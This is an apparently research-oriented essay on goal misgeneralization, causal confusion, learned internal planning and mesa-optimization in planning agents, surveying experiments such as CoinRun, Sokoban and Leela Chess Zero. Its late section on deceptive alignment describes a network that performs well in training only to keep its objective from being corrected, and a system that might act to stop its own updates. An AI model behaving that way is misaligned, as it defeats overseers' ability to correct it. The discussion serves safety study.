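*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents pursuing a proxy goal. The researchers trained agents on simple video games with PPO, a model-free method in which the actor learns from rewards and a critic's estimates, without a world model or a planner. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the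 researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Even without those levels, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

Their other games produced other proxies. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. Given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

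An actor and a critic trained on the same rewards can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's value estimates on 950 images and found that it gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that had learned to seek the states the critic valued most would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This is the result most directly relevant to planning agents, because many of them also have an actor and a critic, and correcting one may not correct the other.

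*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added to the definition a requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. One agent in the paper collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The 25-step episodes contained the information needed to learn the right goal, since the agent received rewards for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields worked well enough there.

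In another example, an agent learned to follow a partner, although it was not trained by imitation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and a partner that visited them in that order was often present during training. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that used a bad order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than random movement, even though its inputs included the negative rewards it was receiving. This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. After ten examples of sums with two unknowns each, the language model Gopher responded to a request to evaluate 6 + 2 with "What's 6?"

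Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. The coin remains the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it. In a more systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They fitted one score per object to part of the results, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required such consistency, because each training maze had only one goal.

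Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. It is therefore hard to predict which cue a network will follow. Brown and Young also found that agents retrained on a second goal kept some attraction to features of the first. This might matter for an actor that copies a poor early planner and then a better one, although the goal changed in their experiment, which does not happen in expert iteration.

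### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

The agents in those experiments learned from rewards. An actor that learns from a planner's choices is more like the systems studied in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person and can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. When the network drives by itself, the light comes on only if it brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to attend to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

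De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner could see. Learners with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match learners without it or failed completely. In Pong, the learner with the extra information predicted the expert's moves on unseen demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's driving experiment in a video game. Networks that could see the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better, but scored 145 for distance driven, against 269 for networks that could not. They also had about twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot.

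A planner's successive actions are usually similar, so an actor that learns to copy them from several recent camera frames could make the same mistake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this form of causal confusion as widespread, and notes that de Haan and colleagues had mostly used simplified environments where they added the misleading cue themselves.

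An actor can be causally confused without pursuing a proxy goal. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, for example, isn't steering towards some other outcome. These experiments show that a copier can rely on the wrong cue and still have almost no error on held-out data, so such data is a poor test of what the actor has learned. The CoinRun agent competently pursues a proxy, but it didn't learn by copying. The lamp follower would have to learn by copying to pursue a proxy competently, and neither line of experiments tests that.

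### How rare can conflicts be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined what happens between 0% and 2%. A level is one configuration of an environment. In a share $\alpha$ of training levels, and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels, pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return by more than $C$. In the remaining levels, pursuing the proxy as well as possible never reduces the true return. Their first theorem, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, concerns training that maximises the average return and stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, such training could produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return.

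In the warehouse, a correct delivery scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The lamp follower's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible in training but 0.5 below it in deployment. The theorem establishes only that training could end with such a policy. How likely this is depends on the network and the training method.

Their second theorem replaces the average with regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a level $\theta$ and the return of the policy $\pi$:

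$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary now selects training levels to maximize the policy's regret, and the policy learns to minimize this worst case. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal on every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on any level, and its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels. Against the lamp follower, the adversary would choose only conflicting episodes, where the lamp follower's regret is 1.

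The experiments used three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of conflicting levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on conflicting levels. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced proxy-seeking agents until conflicting levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold.

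Regret-based training usually did better, and in the corner task every regret-based method tested was robust when 1% of levels were conflicting. The strongest method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small edits to them. When it was given the exact best achievable return, the agents it trained learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every share of conflicting levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. Even with no conflicting levels at the start, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them.

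The best possible return on a level is rarely known exactly, so the more realistic version of ACCEL estimated it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. In the chest task, this version did worse than ordinary training. High returns on the conflicting levels were hard to get by chance, so the estimate made those levels seem less useful for training than they were. A planning agent might have a better estimate, because it can compare the predicted cost of the actor's choice with that of the planner's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this, and the estimate would be only as good as the predictions.

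### How far does this carry over to planning agents?

Langosco and colleagues, Brown and Young, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO in all their reinforcement learning experiments. A non-exhaustive search found no goal-misgeneralization experiments on Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC agents.

Two related results come from agents that plan. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero performed considerably worse when it played from its policy network alone. In some positions, the network also picked a winning move while predicting a loss. This mismatch resembles the disagreement between actor and critic in CoinRun, but playing worse is a loss of capability and does not reveal another goal. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied planners that generate their own target states and found that most pursue unreachable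 ones. Adding a learned check that rejects such targets improved the planners' performance. Zhao connects the problem to goal misgeneralization but did not set out to test for it.

The case with no conflicting episodes is the same here, because it does not depend on where the training signal comes from. If the lamp and the label always agree, the planner's choices, the rewards and the explicit cost are all consistent with both interpretations.

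The thresholds probably don't carry over to an actor that copies a planner. A PPO agent that runs past the coin receives no reward and has to discover by trial and error what it should have done. A planner provides the right action, so a copying actor learns more from each conflicting episode. But 1% may still not be enough, since de Haan and colleagues' learners also had an expert's action for every state and still picked the wrong cue. The share a copying actor needs is an open question that could be answered fairly easily by repeating the grid-world experiments with a planner as the teacher.

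### Asking the planner about the conflicts

Defenders of planning agents can reasonably reply that the planner can choose an action in any state, so engineers can set the lamp and the label independently, run the planner on the resulting states and add its choices to the actor's training data. If the lamp and the label conflict in half of the episodes, the lamp carries no information about the correct bay. The lowest loss an actor can reach using only the lamp then rises from 0.056 to 0.693 nats, while the loss of an actor that reads the label stays at 0.

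This works under two conditions. The conflicting cases have to get into the data, and the planner has to be right about them.

The first condition is easy to meet if somebody suspects the lamp, or if the training simulator happens to vary lamps and labels separately. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a related method that varies the starting state to identify inputs that do not influence the expert, then hides those inputs from the learner. The method needs no further answers from the expert, but they tested it only on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm. DAgger, which collects the expert's answers for states the actor visits, helps only if the actor comes across conflicts.

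De Haan and colleagues found a way to look for conflicts without knowing in advance what they are. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a separate policy for each subset, and query the expert in the states where these policies disagree most. A lamp policy and a label policy would disagree in exactly the conflicting episodes. On two control tasks, this method earned higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries. To match it, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other. The method needs inputs that separate the relevant factors cleanly, and expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that a policy's agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict its score. On those games, they did better by running the candidate policies and comparing their total rewards.

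No method of this kind can find a conflict that never occurs in the available states. Shah and colleagues observe that many features stay fixed throughout any training. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learned its user's habits before the pandemic and kept booking restaurants after it began. Since training can't vary everything, they suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the game of that name, takes a similar approach and learns several hypotheses about the reward. In a planning agent, disagreement among several actors could instead trigger a full search.

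The second condition, that the planner is right, is harder to check. The planner depends on a world model, which may have learned from the same one-sided data as the actor. If the robot nearly always drove to the lit bay in that data, the world model can predict where it will end up from the lamp alone and largely ignore the steering. It would then make steering towards the dark bay look useless, so the planner's choices in the manufactured conflicts would be unreliable. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested a range of world models on new goals that recombined familiar states and actions. The models had difficulty even when the training data covered each state and each action separately, and the paper warns against models that learn shortcuts from the behaviour in the data instead of the effects of actions.

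The actor can also influence the planner's output. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model and uses its policy network to decide which moves to examine. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested how well the model supports search without this guidance. It suggests that the policy network makes the search more efficient and may also keep it away from moves for which the model is less accurate. A manufactured conflict would send the search towards such moves. With the guidance left on, a lamp-following actor would mostly suggest routes to the lit bay.

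A better world model does not solve every version of this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner that scores its predictions with a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, more accurate predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner becomes better at reaching the wrong outcome. A critic can be biased too. If it has learned to predict low costs near the lamp, the planner may label the conflicting episodes with actions that favour the lamp, and relabelling would then teach the actor the proxy it was supposed to remove.

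In a simulator, engineers can check the planner's labels by running its plans and measuring the true cost. Where this check is possible, relabelling is a strong remedy for known or sampled conflicts. It is much weaker for a robot whose only model of unusual situations was learned from ordinary ones.

### Behaving as if it had a goal

So far, "pursuing a proxy goal" has described behaviour. Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the system's behaviour can be seen as performing well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or wants anything. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: it is optimising some reward, or it is following a fixed rule. They count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if the first explanation fits better and the intended reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they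 never formally define "low". On a small grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

The lamp follower could pass such a test just by turning towards the brightest part of the image. Or it could represent "the lit bay" as a destination and use that representation to choose a route. The two actors would behave alike in an open hall but might differ if a shelf hid the lamp, because the first would have nothing to turn towards, while the second could remember where the bay was. Behavioural tests like this narrow down the possibilities, but to show that the actor represents a destination, researchers would have to find the representation in the network and show that changing it sends the robot somewhere else. Brown and Young's consistent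 scores don't establish this either, since a network can make consistent choices without storing a ranking. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, which would require a search inside the network as well as a goal.

The distinction affects how we should expect the robot to behave. A robot that turns towards bright patches will take parcels to the wrong bay, while one that represents the lit bay as its destination and can also plan might discover that switching on a nearer lamp gets it to its goal sooner.

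Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and others have a more basic objection to the inner/outer split. They argue that it treats the loss function as a goal that the network either adopts or fails to adopt, whereas training only computes updates from particular situations and strengthens whatever computations led to lower loss there. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which shapes a statue without resembling it. On this view, people only need a network that behaves well, and requiring both a loss that perfectly expresses what they want and a network that cares about exactly that loss turns one difficult task into two that may be harder.

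The warehouse example supports much of this. In the case without conflicts, "copy a planner that reads labels" and "copy a planner that follows lamps" would produce identical updates at every step. The designers know which one they meant, but nothing in the training process makes either one the real objective that the actor failed to absorb.

The objection doesn't affect the comparison that matters for safety. Shah and colleagues describe inner misalignment as a gap between the objective used to build a system and the one that best describes its behaviour, and this gap exists whether or not the actor was ever supposed to hold a copy of the loss. Putting a parcel in the wrong bay is a failure by the explicit cost under any theory of training. The objection does change how to choose a loss and a set of training episodes. LePlanner's loss penalises unfamiliar actions, which nobody wants as an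 end in itself, and a training warehouse where half the lamps are wrong imitates the real one poorly. Both are used for their effect on the network, and Turner would have engineers think about all of training this way.

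## Can an actor learn to plan internally, and toward what objective?

An actor with a proxy goal would be more dangerous if it could also plan. To plan without the agent's planner, it would have to search inside its forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one action. Engineers call an actor reactive because the code around the network runs no search when it acts, but the network's weights could still implement an unintended search learned during training.

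### When training might favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term "mesa-optimizer", also set out conditions that should make one more likely. Variety of tasks is probably the most important. Training can tune the network's response to each situation in advance, or it can build a general search that works out a response when the situation arises. A simple model compares the two:

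$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right].$$

$P$ is the total optimisation that training can supply, in bits (each bit halves the set of remaining candidates). $N$ is the number of situations that need different responses, $x$ is the optimisation that the network does in each situation, and $f(x)$ is the optimisation that training needs to build a network capable of this. Training has to spread the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits over all $N$ situations, while a search by the network can concentrate on the current one.

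With the invented figures $P=1{,}000$ and $f(x)=10x^2$, the best $x$ for 20 situations is 1 bit, and the total is 50.5 bits per situation, hardly more than the 50 that tuning alone would give. For 200 situations, the best $x$ is 10 bits, twice the 5 that tuning alone would give. The model assumes the situations have nothing in common, so it exaggerates the advantage of search.

$N$ depends on how much of the planner's work an actor takes over. LeCun wants an agent to run several actors, each for a practised skill. An actor that only picks up cups would gain little from search, but a single actor for everything a household robot does might gain a lot.

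Pressure to compress also favours internal planning. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a short description of complicated behaviour. A general method for finding paths takes less space than a list of every turn through a long maze. This argument applies well to an actor that copies a planner, because a search program, a world model and a cost function generate everything it has to copy. But the actor would need its own version of all three, and a world model may not be small.

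Limited computation per step makes it harder for an actor to learn to plan internally. A network with a few layers can't compute the 45,000 predicted transitions that CEM used for one plan in LePlanner's comparison, so it could fit only a smaller and more selective search. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, and memory between steps to make them more likely, since a network with memory can continue a search over several steps. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search through small improvements, which is difficult if a partial search doesn't improve performance.

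However, if a mesa-optimizer does arise under a time limit, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be more likely to pursue a proxy, because working out what serves the full objective takes more computation than following a ready-made proxy.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without a world model or planner. Later researchers examined a version with three recurrent layers, which keep a memory between moves. The network runs through these layers three times per move. Its success rate rose by 4.7% when it could process the opening position several times before moving,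 which suggested that it used the time to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a DRC network. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted the agent's movements. Both did far better than probes that received only the board.

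A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 to test where the agent walked and 200 to test where it pushed a box. They edited the activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the next step. The agent walked the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer edited, and pushed the box the long way in 56–81%. Edits in random directions succeeded in 28–34% of the walking levels and 4–32% of the box levels. The plan read by the probes also became more accurate while the agent stood still. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the agent's ability to benefit from extra time appeared together with a plan that the probes could read.

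Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on hard levels from the standard benchmark. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted any edit that produced an alternative direction that did not obviously jam the box.

They also explained a habit that looks like a failure to pursue the reward. The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward by 0.1. When such a circle began, the agent's plans were worse than usual, but they then improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Giving the network six extra thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent was evidently accepting a small penalty to gain time to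 plan and avoid a larger one, so anyone who inferred its goal from those few steps would have been wrong.

It was less clear whether the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value for each competing plan, and in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the best.

In 2025, a study of the weights led to a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board, hold parts of planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The plan forms as follows:

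1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets with directions of movement.
2. Learned weights extend these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square or a few at a time.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

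Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer and consider it settled that such agents exist. I think the claim depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition, which requires a search for options that score well on an *explicitly represented* objective. The network does build alternative paths and discard some, but the same activations hold both a path and its apparent value, so it is hard to identify a separate objective.

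As far as an objective can be identified, it is close to the trained one. Targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it, which fits a reward for placing boxes on targets. But these path strengths do not include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They regard this difference from the trained objective as benign. The preference for short routes resembles the ready-made proxies that Hubinger and colleagues predicted, since training built it into the search, so the network does not need to count steps.

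A difference like this could matter more in LeCun's agent. If the configurator lowered the weight on saving time, the planner would adjust at once. An actor with a built-in preference for short routes would not adjust unless it took that weight as an input and had trained on different values of it.

DRC's design also helps it plan in Sokoban, because its internal grids match the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

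### Look-ahead in a network that copies a search

DRC learned from rewards. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, is closer to an actor that copies a planner. Its policy network learns to predict a tree search's choices and can then choose moves without the search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this policy network on tactical puzzles that it solved. They changed each position slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original computation, one square at a time, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. The effect was unusually large for squares where a piece would land later in the solution. Blocking a single connection between the landing squares of the first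 move and the third (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) also had a large effect. A probe could predict the third move from the activations.

They tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim to have found a search that compares lines. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also gives evidence that the network considers several lines, although this varies greatly with the position.

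Those results are consistent with look-ahead that serves the trained objective, which is to predict what the search would choose. But Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved, where a different objective would be harder to detect. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off the later layers of the same network to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, using the same filters that gave 23,601 solved ones.

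Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The future moves of the correct solution were present in the activations and still influenced the output, but later layers shifted the network towards safer play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its value output, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. That rate alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because most solutions were checks and captures, and a general push towards aggression would help find them whatever had caused the error.

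Sandmann and colleagues also calculated the training target for these positions. It put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the network failed by its own training objective. The network's look-ahead was consistent with that objective, but a learned tendency to play safe overrode it. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about mesa-optimizers, in which the internal search pursues the wrong goal. The target is the distribution of visits in the engine's search, and the engine plays the most visited move, so the full engine would normally have found the solution that its policy network rejected.

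Strong play without a search program does not by itself show that a network looks ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' 2024 chess transformer, which learned from the evaluations of the conventional engine Stockfish, could choose its moves by internal search or by very good pattern recognition. To find out which, researchers would need to intervene on its activations, as they did with Leela's.

### Does a general agent need a world model?

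An actor would need some internal model of the world to plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals has one, in a particular sense.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and faces transition probabilities that don't change. Its policy takes a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

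$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate $\delta$ of 10%, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with up to 101.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door $n$ times and can succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times or if it opens more than $k$ times, but its first action must show which outcome it is aiming for. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches indicates how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

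The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is optimal only for immediate results, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not cover an actor that reproduces a planner's choices for one fixed cost, since that actor does not take varied goals as input. A controller such as LePlanner's, which receives a picture of the goal, is closer to the theorem's agent, but it would also have to succeed at long sequences of subgoals for the theorem to apply.

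None of this shows what goal an agent has. The proof takes the goal as given and assumes the agent is good at reaching it. The lamp follower does not meet that assumption for the goal of delivering parcels to the labelled bay, because it fails when the lamp and label conflict. The theorem does not predict where else it might go. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

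The theorem weakens the reassuring argument that an actor with no separate world model lacks the knowledge to plan for anything other than its training cost. If the actor is general enough, its policy contains that knowledge, and an accurate model of the world can be used to plan for any objective.

### Would a second optimiser arise beside the first?

The commenter who doubted that LeCun's agent would develop a second optimiser reasoned that optimisation emerges because it outperforms the alternatives, so an agent that already has a planner gains little from another. Hubinger and colleagues had made this argument more cautiously in 2019, suggesting that a programmed search, such as AlphaZero's, might reduce the benefit of a learned one. Leela is a direct test of the stronger claim, because its policy network was trained alongside a tree search and still learned to look ahead. The search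 did not remove the pressure to plan internally, because the policy network was trained to predict the search's choices by itself. A programmed planner can even increase that pressure, since its choices are difficult to predict without looking ahead.

A module does not have to optimise anything itself, since it can do its job with learned habits. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish being optimised from carrying out optimisation, and give the example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in but which performs no search. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, a habit even overrode the look-ahead, although following the look-ahead would have lowered the loss.

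Which argument is closer to the truth for a given actor should depend on where its loss is measured. The last column of this table is inferred from the evidence above, not measured.

| What the actor does | What its loss rewards | Pressure to plan internally |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the planner's choices, as in Leela or BMPC | Predicting the result of a search without running it | High where the choice depends on distant consequences |
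| Trains inside the world model and acts alone, as in Dreamer | Low predicted cost from its own actions | Also high in such tasks, since no planner corrects it |
| Corrects plans with the world model's help, as in LePlanner or RP1 | A good final plan | Lower, because the world model supplies the predictions |
| Suggests a first plan, with a loss measured after the planner improves it | A good plan after the search | Lowest, if the search can repair most suggestions |

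A useful experiment would train the same policy network in the first and last of these ways and compare how much look-ahead it learned. If the difference were large, designers who want a simple actor could get one partly through their choice of loss, though that actor might perform badly whenever the planner was switched off.

### What deceptive alignment would add

A network that plans toward a slightly wrong objective, as DRC does, could still reveal this through its behaviour as soon as that objective and the correct one lead to different actions. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well in training only to prevent training from changing its objective.

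In their toy example, a network runs for five episodes and training can modify it only after the first two. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B at once, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. The example assumes that the network knows all this. More generally, three conditions must hold in addition to a mismatched objective:

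- The objective must extend beyond the next update of the weights, so that the network has something to lose by being changed.
- The network must be able to model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end.

A small, frequently retrained actor probably meets none of these conditions. If it learns by copying the planner, its loss compares one action at a time with the planner's choice, and no term rewards it for protecting an objective through later updates. It can influence its own future training, since in BMPC the actor helps to train the critic and in DAgger it determines which states the expert labels. But the copying loss treats those states and labels as fixed, so it doesn't reward the actor for steering them. A lasting objective would have to arise as an accident of generalisation.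 Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most likely when the training set-up itself requires planning across episodes, for example because actions have permanent consequences. An agent that learns continuously in one household fits that description better than one that plays separate Sokoban levels.

Such an actor seems even further from being aware of its training. DRC has only 1.29 million parameters, and its input, a board of coloured squares, contains no information about gradient descent. Other inputs could supply that information. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that forecasts technology shares and learns about its own situation from data on current AI. An actor that received latent states from a world model trained on broad text and video might have access to similar facts, even if the actor remained small.

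Frequent retraining makes the last condition harder to meet, because training has no scheduled end after which a different objective would be safe from correction. The condition could still be met, because it depends on what the network expects, which could be mistaken, and a capable enough system might look for a way to stop the updates itself. Training an actor once, freezing its weights and then deploying it creates the kind of endpoint that the toy example requires.

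## Can a world model trained only to predict acquire goals?

An actor outputs actions, so a goal inside it has an obvious way to affect the world. A world model outputs only forecasts, and in the simplest kind of training those forecasts cannot change the answers they are compared with. Engineers collect a set $D$ of recorded transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. They then adjust the weights $\phi$ of the model $f_\phi$ to reduce

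$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\,\lVert f_\phi(s,a)-s'\rVert^2 .$$

In this pure case, the data do not depend on the model's forecasts, and neither the explicit cost nor the agent's success influences the weights. If such a model could still acquire a goal, excluding the cost from the world model's training would not be enough to make the model safe.

LeCun's world model differs slightly from a pure predictor because training also shapes the encoder that produces the latent states it predicts. Training could therefore reduce the error by making the encoder map every situation to the same vector. Engineers add terms to the loss to prevent this collapse. A collapsed model would be useless, but collapse reduces the error only by changing the network's internal representations, so it would not train the network to influence anything outside the computation.

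### Optimising in order to predict

A network can contain an optimiser without having any goal for the world. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how this can happen in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose the input contains several pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow an unknown linear rule, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. One way is to fit a vector of coefficients $w$ by gradient descent on $\tfrac12\sum_i(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2$. Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

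$$w^\top x=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new $x$ of 3, it gives 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which fits the rule $y=2x$. A simplified attention layer, the basic component of a transformer, can compute this kind of sum. Von Oswald and colleagues found that layers trained on such problems behaved almost exactly like a step of gradient descent, without being programmed to.

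These transformers arguably count as mesa-optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but they optimise the fit to the examples in their input. A robot's world model could use the same method to estimate how slippery a floor is from the last few seconds of movement.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), expects optimisers of this kind to be more or less inevitable in good predictors, and harmless. If an optimiser's internal objective is a poor proxy for accuracy, the model makes bad predictions in unfamiliar situations until further training corrects it, which he regards as a capability problem. This is a little too reassuring, because a planner would act on the bad predictions in the meantime, although any harm would come from prediction errors rather than from the world model pursuing a goal.

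### Predicting agents that have goals

A household robot's world model has to predict what people will do, so it may need to represent their goals. For example, to predict that someone will reach for a cup, it may need to represent that the person wants a drink. This is the person's goal, and the model uses it only for prediction.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and others discuss such predictors, mainly language models. They think a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. The exception matters because a language model can output what the predicted agent would write. Someone might ask for the results of a long research project and unknowingly get a prediction of what a future AI system would produce. Hubinger and his co-authors compare trusting that output to trusting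 a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

Predicted agents have fewer opportunities in a robot's world model, because its forecasts go to a planner instead of to readers. The model also receives the robot's action as an input, so it does not have to predict that action, but it still has to predict what people and other machines will do.

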